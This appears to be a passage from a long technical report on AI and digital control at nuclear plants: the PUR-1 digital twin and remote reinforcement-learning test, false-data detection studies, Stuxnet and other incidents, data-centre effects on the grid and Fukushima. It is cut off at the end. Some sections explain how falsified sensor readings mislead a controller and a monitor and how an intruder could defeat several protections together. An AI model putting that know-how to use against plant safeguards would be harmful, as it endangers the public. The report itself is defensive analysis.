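PUR-1 dates from 1962, and Purdue replaced the reactor's analogue controls with digital ones in 2019. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) calls it the only all-digital reactor that the NRC has licensed and compares its output to the power used by ten microwave ovens. Digital pump controllers failed at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as early as 2006, so the article is too broad in saying that other US reactors have not applied digital technology to their controls.

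The fuel is uranium in thin, aluminium-clad plates under about 5 metres of water, which circulates without pumps. The NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License* limits power to 12 kilowatts, normal operation to 10 kilowatts or less, and fuel and cladding temperatures to 530 °C.

A 3,000-megawatt commercial core produces 300,000 times as much heat as PUR-1. An hour after shutdown, the commercial core gives off about 33 megawatts, while PUR-1 would give off at most about 110 watts, roughly as much as an incandescent light bulb. In an experiment at PUR-1, the water near the pool's surface warmed by about 0.2 °C an hour. At that rate, the water would take 15 days to boil, even if it lost no heat. The reactor therefore has no emergency cooling system, and the worst accident in its safety analysis is the mishandling of a fuel plate.

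PUR-1 is a good place to test whether commands arrive on time and whether a controller can hold power steady. Researchers can't use it to learn what a bad command would do to a power reactor, because it has no turbine, steam generators or pressurized coolant. Its fuel also hardly warms and builds up little xenon, so a controller there doesn't have to handle the slow effects that made Framatome's load-following problem hard.

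### The digital twin and the auxiliary rod

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the reactor. Measurements leave the reactor through a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. The twin's commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, although the paper's summary mentions two-way communication with the reactor. The rig has its own controller and moves an auxiliary rod containing indium, a neutron absorber. Moving the rod changes reactivity slightly, and the reactor's own detectors register the effect.

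The twin can move this rod using several methods, including an ordinary controller, reinforcement learning, and an optimizer with limits on power and reactivity. It also includes a language model that answers questions using operating documents and live data.

Over two cycles of start-up, power changes and shutdown, the digital twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by an average of 9.2%. At a commercial reactor that trips at 118% power, an error that size would be about half the margin between full power and the trip point.

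One neural network in the twin estimates how neutrons are distributed in the core. Its average error was 3.6% against the simulations it was trained on, but 17.8% against measurements from gold foils irradiated in the reactor. The simulator differed from the foil measurements by about 7%. Testing a model only against the simulator it learned from can therefore make it look several times more accurate than it is.

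Echoes from nearby objects also caused false jumps in the readings from the ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position. The team moved the sensor and averaged its readings. Without those corrections, a controller could have responded to movements that never happened.

### What AI did in the 2026 test

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test that linked the laboratory's supercomputers, PUR-1 and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho with an ordinary control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model to make the loop more autonomous. The system calculated movements of an auxiliary rod, smoothed out small fluctuations and kept power steady without anyone at the reactor moving a control rod by hand.

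The laboratory says the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". The system worked alongside these controls, so the test's safety did not depend on the learned model being right.

Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the size of the adjustments, the length of the test or the number of movements the learned model chose. The results show that a learned model can help hold a very small reactor steady over a long-distance link, but they do not cover starting a reactor, following large changes in demand or responding to a fault. In March, Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, presented a project to validate semi-autonomous control on PUR-1 and demonstrate it for VSLIMM, a microreactor design from the University of New Mexico.

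### Delays and lost links

A remote controller always acts on slightly old readings. Suppose that a simple controller corrects power at a rate proportional to the error it last received:

dx/dt = −K × x(t − τ)

Here x is the true error in power, K is the strength of the response and τ is the total delay. With a short delay, the error dies away. If K × τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone, and power swings further each time. A controller with a K of 1 per second becomes unstable when the delay exceeds 1.6 seconds. With a K of 0.1 per second, it stays stable with a delay of nearly 16 seconds but takes ten times as long to correct a real disturbance.

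Delays that vary at random are harder to design for. *Fractional Order Fuzzy Control of Nuclear Reactor Power with Thermal-Hydraulic Effects* (2013), a simulation study, cites earlier work in which a small random delay destabilized a well-tuned control loop.

At Purdue, encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took 390 milliseconds on average. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 15 milliseconds. PUR-1's control system updates once a second, which leaves 610 milliseconds for the twin's calculations, or 220 if the return message takes another 390.

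The twin's calculations fit within the 610 milliseconds, but drawing the three-dimensional neutron map sometimes took longer. An operator could then see a map older than the numbers beside it.

When messages stop arriving, the twin estimates the reactor's state with a Kalman filter, a standard method that normally combines a model's prediction with each new measurement but uses the prediction alone during a gap. This works as long as nothing unexpected happens. If a rod sticks during the gap, the estimate will not show it. A screen that presents the estimate as a measurement would then mislead operators, much as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

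The filter also raises an alarm when a measurement differs too much from the prediction. Theos and colleagues give a 5% false-alarm rate as one example setting. At that rate, with one check a second, operators would get 180 false alarms an hour. The design can therefore count alarms over time and respond only to persistent ones, but this also delays the response to a real fault.

A reactor could shut itself down whenever it loses its remote connection. That protects the fuel, but frequent shutdowns could wear out the plant. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If each interruption lasts five minutes, the reactor would shut down about 105 times a year. A local controller that can hold power steady through a short interruption would avoid most of those shutdowns, provided that a separate on-site system can still shut the reactor down.

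### One crew for many reactors

The commercial reason for remote control is to save labour. Chatzidakis suggests in Purdue's article that staff in one control room could monitor several small reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away.

Suppose that one crew looks after 20 reactors, and each has one upset a year that takes an hour to resolve. One crew seems sufficient if the upsets are independent, because two will overlap only about once in 23 years. But a network failure or a faulty software update could affect all 20 reactors in the same hour, leaving the crew three minutes for each.

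US rules for existing plants do not allow this arrangement. A site with one operating power reactor needs at least four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior operators, and a licensed operator must be at the controls at all times.

Part 53, a newer NRC licensing framework for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026 and allows reduced staffing, according to slides from the American Nuclear Society. The law firm Perkins Coie says it creates a category for plants whose accident analysis relies on no human action. These plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of ones the NRC has licensed individually.

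In April 2026 the NRC also proposed Part 57, a framework for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, applicants would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), and a reactor could contain at most 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. In *NRC Part 57*, the Substack writer genathekernel interprets the proposal as allowing one operator, in theory, to run a whole fleet with nobody on site.

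PUR-1 is not a good guide to equipment or fuel damage in microreactors. The 22-megawatt microreactor that Tunkle and colleagues simulated has 2,200 times PUR-1's power, and an hour after shutdown from a long run it would still produce about 240 kilowatts of decay heat. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's office for advanced reactors, describes the risk of such reactors as closer to that of research and test reactors. That may be true of the radiation dose to the public.

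There is still a good safety argument for the new category, because a crew with a blank screen or false readings can do less harm if the reactor can survive an accident without human action. The argument depends on passive cooling and shutdown equipment that remote commands cannot disable.

### How a false reading misleads a controller and a monitor

A controller acts on the reported value of a quantity, which may differ from the true one:

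reported value = true value + d

The controller adjusts the plant until the reported value reaches the target, so an error in the reading shifts the true value by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the target is 100% power and the reading is 5 percentage points too low, the reactor settles at 105%. The display shows 100%, so a monitor that compares the reading with the target detects no deviation.

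A drifting sensor has the same effect, and plants guard against it by comparing several sensors. This works because accidental faults rarely make all the sensors wrong by the same amount. An intruder who falsifies related readings together can make them agree.

Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, point out that false data close to the true values does little harm, so a detector has to detect the difference before it grows large enough to cause damage. They trained a program on PUR-1's normal operation to predict eight signals a short time ahead and look for unusual gaps between the predictions and the readings. On data from the reactor, it detected falsified signals with more than 93% accuracy and less than 1% false positives, and could identify which signals were false.

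Another defence is to add a small known variation to the process and check that the readings reflect it. Old or invented data would lack the variation. This makes control slightly worse, because the variation continuously disturbs the process.

### The NRC-funded detection study

*Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simpler programs could recognize cyber events at PUR-1. In the scenario, an operator presses the trip button but the reactor does not trip. In some versions, false readings make the trip appear to have worked.

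In the comparable conventional case, at Salem in 1983, operators could make up for the failed automatic trip because their instruments showed the reactor was still running. A crew seeing false readings on the console might not know it had to act.

The team altered signals in recordings of the running reactor and never disabled PUR-1's real trip. They changed the trip-button signal to "pressed", then replaced up to three neutron readings with data from genuine trips. They also flooded the network outside the reactor's own systems with traffic. The resulting data covers one normal state and 13 abnormal states made by combining these events, with 67 plant signals and 11 network signals.

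Three programs each made one yes-or-no classification of 20 seconds of data. All three were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The team tested them on events like those in the training data, then on an unfamiliar event with false readings on two other neutron channels.

| Question | Familiar events | Unfamiliar event |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plant data abnormal? | Missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal samples | Missed 361 of 1,540 |
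| Is the network overloaded? | No errors | No errors, after a correction |
| Are readings falsified? | No errors | Found all 1,541 falsified samples, but also flagged 5,981 others |

On the unfamiliar event, the first program missed 23% of the abnormal samples, up from 0.5%. The third labelled every sample as falsified, so it did not distinguish falsified samples from normal ones. Purdue's article reports that the models could detect abnormal cybersecurity events but does not mention these results.

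The second program had to be corrected because it at first classified all the new data as normal. The team traced the error to the temperature of a computer processor, which had happened to be higher when they recorded the normal training data. It was high again during the new test, so the program classified the attack as normal operation. The team found the error by inspecting the decision rules of the program's random forest, which would not have been possible with several of the other methods they tried.

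Even the results on familiar events need caution. The 20-second samples started one second apart, so neighbouring samples shared 19 seconds of data. All the abnormal plant data also used the same 26 minutes of normal running, with false readings copied from 13 real trips. The team appears from the report to have shuffled the samples before dividing them into training and test sets. In that case, the test set contained near-copies of the training data.

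The first program raised no false alarms in 37,560 normal samples. Even if those samples were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.008%, or about seven false alarms a day if the program checked once a second.

The study also gives little evidence that AI can tell sabotage from an ordinary breakdown. The programs could recognize falsified readings or an overloaded network. But the data for a trip that failed through sabotage and one that failed through a malfunction were identical except for their labels, so no program could have told them apart.

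Chatzidakis and colleagues call for more work on what level of detector performance would be acceptable at a nuclear plant. They also warn that a detector adds vulnerabilities, because an intruder might tamper with the training data, outside software and regular retraining it depends on. A plant could limit that risk by letting the detector raise alarms but not change controls.

### Damage and upsets through digital systems

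In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used computer commands to wreck a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator, which shook violently and began to smoke. Nuclear plants rely on diesel generators for emergency power, so a cyberattack could, in principle, damage equipment at a plant badly enough to take months to repair.

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Outside analysts estimate that the plant lost about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. The software made them run at harmful speeds while showing operators normal readings. It damaged no reactor, but it is the clearest real case of what the Purdue researchers study, the manipulation of equipment combined with falsified signals.

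Two disruptions at US reactors involved no attacker. At Browns Ferry Unit 3 in August 2006, the digital controllers of both recirculation pumps stopped responding, and the pumps shut down. The plant's owner traced the failure to excessive traffic on the plant's network. Losing these pumps reduces the flow of water through a boiling-water reactor and can make its power unstable, so the operators shut the reactor down. The plant later installed a firewall to limit traffic to the controllers.

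In March 2008, an engineer at Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia updated software on an office computer that collected plant data. According to press accounts, restarting the computer reset data in the control system, and the plant's systems treated the missing values as a loss of water. The reactor tripped automatically and stayed offline for about two days. The office computer only needed to receive data, but its link also let it change data in the control system. An AI monitor on an office network with the same kind of link could also trip a reactor, even if its predictions were perfect.

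Neither event damaged fuel, and both ended in a trip, as designers intend when a control system fails. A comparable AI failure at a US plant today would most likely also end in an unplanned shutdown.

However, attackers can also target a digital safety system. One attack that Dahm and colleagues list, Triton, reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. The plant shut down without physical damage.

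### Coordinated failures and risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment treats most failures as chance events. Suppose damage requires an initiating event and the failure of three protections, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million initiating events.

If an intruder can disable all three, their failures are no longer independent, and the chance of losing them all is the chance that the intrusion succeeds. A 1 in 1,000 chance would be 1,000 times the estimate for random failures. The intruder may also cause the initiating event and hide the failures from the operators, a combination that seldom occurs by chance.

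The calculation resembles the one for common-cause failure, but engineers can use past events to estimate how often a shared defect, such as the wrong grease, causes failures. An intruder can change tactics after each repair, so past attacks don't reliably predict the next one. Analysts can instead assume that an intrusion has succeeded and work out which protections would still function.

This comparison can also exaggerate the danger. Disabling three protections at once is hard if they use different technologies and separate networks, and an intruder would need detailed knowledge of the plant. Software cannot turn off Doppler feedback, and a mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the control-room screens show.

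### Isolated networks, one-way links and hardwired trips

AI has reduced the labour and skill needed for an intrusion. By late 2026, the most capable models could break into simulated company networks without human help, at least when nobody was defending the networks.

Since 2009, NRC rules have required power plants to protect digital systems that matter for safety, security and emergency response. Plants typically keep those systems on networks isolated from the company network and send data out through data diodes. A typical diode has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so even very capable software can't send a message back through it. A diode at Hatch would have let the office computer collect data from the plant without being able to reset anything there.

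Isolation does not fully protect a plant, because people still carry updates, spare parts and test equipment into it. Stuxnet reached machines that had no connection to the internet. Plants therefore also control portable devices and check software before installing it.

Chatzidakis describes encryption based on quantum principles as unbreakable, but even perfect encryption protects messages only while they travel between sites. It would not stop a faulty sensor, or a computer that an intruder already controls, from sending a false reading.

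A hardwired trip connects the sensors to the trip breakers through dedicated circuits, with no network or shared software in between. In the earlier example, where a false reading let power settle at 105%, such a trip would still shut the reactor down if the true power rose to the trip level. It would not help if it took its signal from the same falsified source as the controller. An all-digital reactor could keep a similar safeguard by using a manual switch that directly cuts the current to the magnets holding the rods.

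Remote control conflicts with the strongest of these defences, because a reactor that accepts outside commands cannot rely on links that only send data out. PUR-1 avoids the conflict by sending commands to a separate rod that has only a small effect on the reactor. A commercial microreactor would need remote commands to do more, but its designers could still limit them with local hardware. For example, the hardware could cap how fast power rises and accept a remote order to shut down, but require someone on site to reset a trip. An intruder could then still shut down the reactor and cut off a remote town's electricity, but could not restart the reactor after a trip.

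## AI on the grid side, and station blackout at Fukushima

A plant that accepts no outside commands still depends on the grid. Its power lines carry electricity to customers and, after the reactor shuts down, bring in electricity to run the cooling pumps. AI can disturb that connection. Data centres that train and run AI models draw hundreds of megawatts and can change their demand within seconds. A mistake by AI software that helps run the grid could affect many plants at once. The conventional accident to compare with this is a station blackout.

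### How a grid upset reaches a reactor

*Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), from Spain's nuclear regulator CSN, describes how a plant distributes its electricity. Normal busbars feed ordinary equipment, including the main coolant pumps, and safety busbars feed the equipment needed to keep the plant safe. The grid or the plant's own generator can supply both. If voltage or frequency on the safety busbars drops too low, diesel generators start and take over.

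A load rejection is the sudden loss of the demand on the generator, for example when a breaker opens. Steam keeps driving the turbine, but the generator no longer resists, so the machine speeds up. At full power, the share of normal speed that it gains each second is:

rate = 1/(2H)

Here H is the energy stored in the spinning machine divided by its rated power. If H is 4 seconds, the turbine gains 12.5% of its rated speed each second and would reach a typical overspeed limit of 110% in 0.8 seconds. Steam valves normally close before then. At Salem in 1991 they closed but then reopened, and stuck solenoid valves in the overspeed protection failed to shut them again, so the turbine broke apart.

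When the turbine's steam valves shut, the plant has to send steam around the turbine or release it, and the reactor often trips. If the grid has failed too, the main coolant pumps stop, and removing decay heat depends on the diesel generators and any steam-driven pumps. Low grid frequency can trip a reactor even before the power fails, because the coolant pumps slow down as the frequency drops.

### The blackout at Fukushima Daiichi

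On 11 March 2011 an earthquake tripped the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. It also damaged breakers in the switchyard of Units 1 and 2, according to the IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*, and the whole site lost grid power. The diesel generators started and powered the safety systems in all three units, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), so at that point this was still an ordinary loss of offsite power.

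The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's owner, it flooded the diesel generators, other electrical equipment and the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling. Some batteries also flooded, and others ran down. Okamoto's *Discussion on Station Blackout* (2021) distinguishes losing all alternating current from losing all electric power, including batteries. This difference partly explains why the three cores failed on different days.

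| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating current lost | 15:37, 11 March | 15:41, 11 March | 15:38, 11 March |
| Last core cooling stopped | About the same time | About 13:25, 14 March | 02:42, 13 March |
| Core damage began (estimates) | Evening of 11 March | Evening of 14 March | Morning of 13 March |

Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the core without pumps, but the loss of battery power closed its valves, and the staff did not realize for hours that the condenser had stopped working. Unit 2 also lost its batteries, but its steam-driven pump happened to be running at the time and kept going without controls for almost three days. Unit 3's batteries survived and powered the controls for its steam-driven pumps for a day and a half.

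Once injection stopped, the water level fell, the fuel overheated and melted, and molten material leaked out of the reactor vessels, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station (NPS) Accident* (2013). Crews pumped in water from outside, but some of it escaped through side paths nobody had noticed. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. Grid power did not reach Units 1 and 2 again until 20 March.

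At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then disabled backup diesel generators. An error in grid software could cause only the first of these failures. A station blackout would also require the diesels to fail for some other reason, such as a latent fault that a monitor had not detected.

### Data centres that drop off the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Breakers disconnected the line and automatically tried to reconnect it, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it at data centres, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

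The grid's own equipment had not disconnected any of the data centres. Data centres switch to batteries and generators when voltage dips, and many use a control that counts the dips. After three dips in a minute, a typical control moves the building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Grid frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047, and voltage reached 7% above nominal.

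A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the first findings of the regional grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion. A conductor had pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. Total demand fell by roughly 3,800 megawatts, and frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

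These are measurements, but of data centres in general. Dominion says the two clusters in northern Virginia handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, so much of the lost demand may have been unrelated to AI.

Frequency is probably the smaller concern for reactors on a grid this large. If the frequency started at exactly 60 hertz both times, it rose by 0.01 hertz for every 320 to 410 megawatts of lost demand. The two clusters can draw at most about 6,430 megawatts. At that rate, losing all of it would raise the frequency by 0.16 to 0.20 hertz and make a turbine run about 0.3% fast.

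Voltage is a more serious concern, because in 2026 each loss of demand helped to cause the next. Generators hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing work. One generator near the Virginia clusters absorbed 266 megavolt-amperes of it. A generator that reaches its limit can't absorb any more, and its protection may disconnect it, which for a nuclear plant would be a load rejection.

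### How load swings could crack a turbine shaft

Data centres can also disturb generators without disconnecting from the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power readings from a large training job. The processors (GPUs) calculate in step, then pause together to exchange results, and their power use drops close to idle during the pause. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swing at 667 watts per GPU, or about 67 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs.

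A turbine-generator is a row of heavy rotors joined by steel shafts that twist slightly. Demand on the grid acts as a brake on the generator at one end, so when demand swings, the shafts twist back and forth. The rotors rock against each other most easily at certain natural frequencies, called torsional modes. If demand swings at one of those frequencies, each push adds to the last, and the twisting grows until friction and other losses balance it. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 to 30 seconds as the typical time constant for such an oscillation to die away. The oscillation takes about as long to build up.

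Repeated twisting can start a crack in a shaft and make it grow, a process called fatigue. Below a certain stress, the endurance limit, steel suffers practically no fatigue damage. Above it, the damage also depends on the number of cycles. At 15.83 hertz, a shaft goes through a million cycles in 17.5 hours.

*Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation* (Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi, 2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, models how fluctuating data center demand affects a large nuclear unit and a smaller conventional one.

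| Modelled unit | Frequency of the swing | Shaft torque from a power swing of 4% of the unit's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1,500 MVA | 15.83 Hz (torsional mode) | 48% of rated torque |
| Nuclear, 1,500 MVA | 6 Hz | 4% |
| Conventional, 892 MVA | 15.71 Hz (torsional mode) | 104% |
| Conventional, 892 MVA | 6 Hz | 4% |

In the nuclear case, a data centre's demand swung by 120 megawatts, and 69 of those reached the generator. Whether that would damage the shaft depends on its endurance limit, which plant owners often don't know. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, explain how the Texas grid operator ERCOT would calculate the tolerable swing:

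allowed swing at the generator = endurance limit / amplification

The example uses an endurance limit of 10% of rated torque. Because the nuclear unit amplifies swings by a factor of about 12, the allowed swing is 0.83% of its rating, or 12.5 megawatts. If 57% of the data centre's swing reaches the generator, the data centre could swing by about 22 megawatts without exceeding the limit. The modelled swing is 120 megawatts, more than five times that.

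These results assume that the swing hits the torsional mode, which most of the swing from AI training would not do. Choukse and colleagues measured most of the energy between 0.2 and 3 hertz, whereas shaft modes begin at about 7. An abrupt swing does contain faster components. For a square wave of size ΔP that is high for a share d of each cycle, the nth component has an amplitude of:

aₙ = (2ΔP/nπ) × |sin(nπd)|

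For a 67-megawatt swing that repeats about once a second, with d = 0.8, the 16th component is 1.6 megawatts. It would add about 0.7% of rated torque in the modelled nuclear unit, far below the 10% in ERCOT's example.

Faster swings are the greater danger. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that AI training can also produce fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz during its high-power phase. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports that ERCOT recorded a large load oscillating by about 50 megawatts at around 23 hertz in October 2024. Zhang and Rose list a data-centre oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 hertz on Dominion's grid. AI training may not have caused either oscillation, since faulty power electronics can produce the same effect.

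A mode with a time constant of 4 seconds or more responds strongly only within a band less than 0.1 hertz wide, so most oscillations will fall outside it. But Zhang and Rose warn that a load's pattern can change with its software. A new version of a training program could shift a harmless oscillation to a shaft's natural frequency, and nobody at the power plant would know about the update.

Conventional causes have broken shafts in this way. At the Mohave coal plant in Nevada, an electrical resonance with a long transmission line wrecked a generator's shaft system in 1970 and again in 1971. In their slides, Arritt and colleagues also describe a crack in the low-pressure rotor of a 617-megawatt unit, driven mainly by torsional oscillation. Staff found the crack from a change in vibration, and the repair took 8 to 10 months. Arritt and colleagues do not link that crack to a data centre, and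 no data centre is confirmed to have cracked a nuclear plant's shaft. Such a crack would probably cause equipment damage and a trip, though a shaft that broke at speed could do as much harm as Salem's runaway turbine.

Data-centre owners can reduce the swings. Choukse and colleagues tested software that gives GPUs filler calculations during the pauses. It slowed training by less than 5% but wasted energy. They also propose building limits into the processors and putting batteries in the racks. ERCOT has proposed a cap of 10 megawatts, from peak to trough, on swings between 0.1 and 55 hertz. Hossain and colleagues object that utilities have given no solid justification for such numbers. Tesla, which sells large batteries, funded their study.

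Researchers also disagree about how to calculate a better limit. Arritt and colleagues think simple grid models can show how much of a swing each generator receives, and doubt that detailed models are reliable enough for setting limits. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DC-TORQ*, argue that each generator's share depends on the frequency of the swing because of how the network and the shafts interact, and derive equations that include this effect. They have tested the method only on standard computer models of grids. Measuring the natural frequencies of a particular nuclear plant's shaft would help whichever side is right.

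### Data centres beside nuclear plants

Amazon has a data centre connected to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected an amended agreement that would have supported the data centre's expansion, citing grid reliability and cost fairness, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Blocks PJM Proposal to Expand Amazon Data Center Load*.

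How a large electrical load beside a nuclear plant could affect the reactor is still a matter of analysis. *Considerations for Behind-the-Meter Large Electrical Loads* (Klein, 2025) lists what a plant should study first, including load rejection, the offsite power supply and the settings that protect the generator.

Suppose a 500-megawatt data centre stands beside a 1,250-megawatt reactor and switches to backup power after a voltage dip. The 500 megawatts flow to the grid instead, and the turbine barely changes speed. But the fault that caused the dip may also have taken one of the plant's own lines out of service. If the remaining lines can't carry the extra power, protection systems may disconnect the generator. One fault would then have caused a full load rejection and weakened the grid supply that the plant needs after it trips. A generator this close to a data centre would also take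 a larger share of its load swings, because less of the grid would help absorb them.

### US rules for large loads

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that sudden load losses and oscillations develop in seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), that covers computing loads, including those that share a site with a power plant. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions by 3 August, but they face no penalty if they ignore the recommended actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

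On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of 2026. The largest Virginia event happened six days later. Wharton expects the first standards to cover connection requirements and the data planners need for their models. Minimum requirements for staying connected through a voltage dip should follow in 2027, so until then no national standard will cover the behaviour that caused both Virginia events.

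### AI in grid dispatch and control

Grid operators use machine learning mostly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Conventional optimization programs then set the output of power plants every few minutes, and simpler automatic controls correct imbalances between supply and demand every few seconds. Newer AI tools mostly handle text and planning. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI that reads reports of equipment outages, and PJM, another grid operator, announced work with Google on studies of how to connect new power plants. Machine-learning programs that switch lines or redirect power are still largely confined to research.

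A bad forecast alone is unlikely to trip reactors. If a model underestimated a demand of 100,000 megawatts by 3%, the shortfall would be 3,000 megawatts. PJM lost more than that within about two minutes in July 2026. A forecast shortfall would normally develop more slowly, and automatic controls would respond to the measured frequency as it developed.

An error about the state of the grid would be more dangerous. If a tool misread an outage report and listed a disconnected line as in service, operators would run the grid in a condition they had not studied, and the next ordinary fault might overload other lines. Every reactor in the region would be exposed to the same falling frequency.

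Conventional software has already contributed to such a failure. On 14 August 2003, a hidden bug disabled the control-room alarms of FirstEnergy, which also owned Davis-Besse. Its grid operators did not know the alarms had failed, and for more than an hour they missed signs that their lines were going out of service. The blackout that followed tripped nine US reactors. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, notes that generators' protection settings that day made sense for each plant alone but together disconnected a huge amount of supply. It sees the same pattern in data centres now.

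### How reactors behaved in the Iberian blackout

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what reactors do when a whole grid fails, whatever the reason. AI did not cause it. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes it to a combination of factors that included oscillations, weak voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators.

Voltage rose first. As generators disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised voltage further, much as disconnecting data centres did in Virginia. At Almaraz II, the generator was absorbing 500 megavolt-amperes when it reached a limit in its voltage control, and its voltage rose to 108.6% of the rated value. Frequency then collapsed, and all four operating reactors tripped because the frequency of the power supplied to their coolant pumps was too low.

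Spain's other three reactors were already shut down but still needed power for cooling. Diesel generators started at all seven reactors. One of Trillo's four safety diesels failed to start, and another generator took over automatically. Grid power returned after 5 to 15 hours, and three plants lost some of their restored lines again while the grid was unstable. CSN concluded that safety was never compromised.

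A rough calculation shows why shared blackouts still matter. Suppose each reactor has two diesels, each diesel fails 2% of the time, and 5% of failures have a shared cause. Using the same formula as for redundant pumps, the chance of losing both is:

D = (0.95 × 0.02)² + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0014

If seven such reactors lose grid power at the same time, the chance that at least one of them has a station blackout is about 1%. For a single reactor, the yearly frequency of station blackout is the frequency of losing grid power multiplied by D, the probability that such a loss leads to a station blackout. If the grid fails once in 33 years, the reactor would have one station blackout in about 25,000 years. If faulty grid software added one regional blackout every 20 years, the frequency would rise to one in about 9,000 years.

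Most of those blackouts would not damage the core, because plants also have steam-driven pumps, extra generators or portable equipment. But after a regional blackout, several plants may need fuel deliveries and outside help on the same day, while traffic lights and telephones are out.

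## How regulators and analysts look for AI hazards before deployment

Engineers try to find failures like these before a plant installs the software. Their oldest methods identify parts that could break, but an AI system can give a harmful command while every part works. A newer method covers that case but doesn't produce the failure rates that risk analysts need. Regulators have so far published principles, reviewed their own rules and held workshops, but have written few requirements specific to AI.

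### Broken parts and unsafe commands

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start by listing every component in a table, then write down how each can fail, what would happen as a result and how anyone would notice. For a water-level sensor, they might write that the reading sticks at 50%, the controller stops correcting the level, and operators see a flat line.

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a reactor failing to trip. Analysts ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach basic events such as a failed relay. They then work out the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the unwanted event. If one basic event is enough, it is a single point of failure.

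Both methods can miss accidents in which nothing relevant is broken. At Three Mile Island, the valve light correctly showed that the power holding the valve open was off, but operators misread it. A table of the light's failures would have included a burnt-out bulb, but probably not operators misreading a working one.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of every controller, human or machine, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. For each command they ask whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways:

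- The controller doesn't give the command when the plant needs it.
- The controller gives it when the plant doesn't need it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A continuous command lasts too long or stops too soon.

Finally, they look for causes, such as a controller with a poor decision rule, an inaccurate model of the plant, or missing or incorrect feedback.

### Idaho National Laboratory's digital trip system

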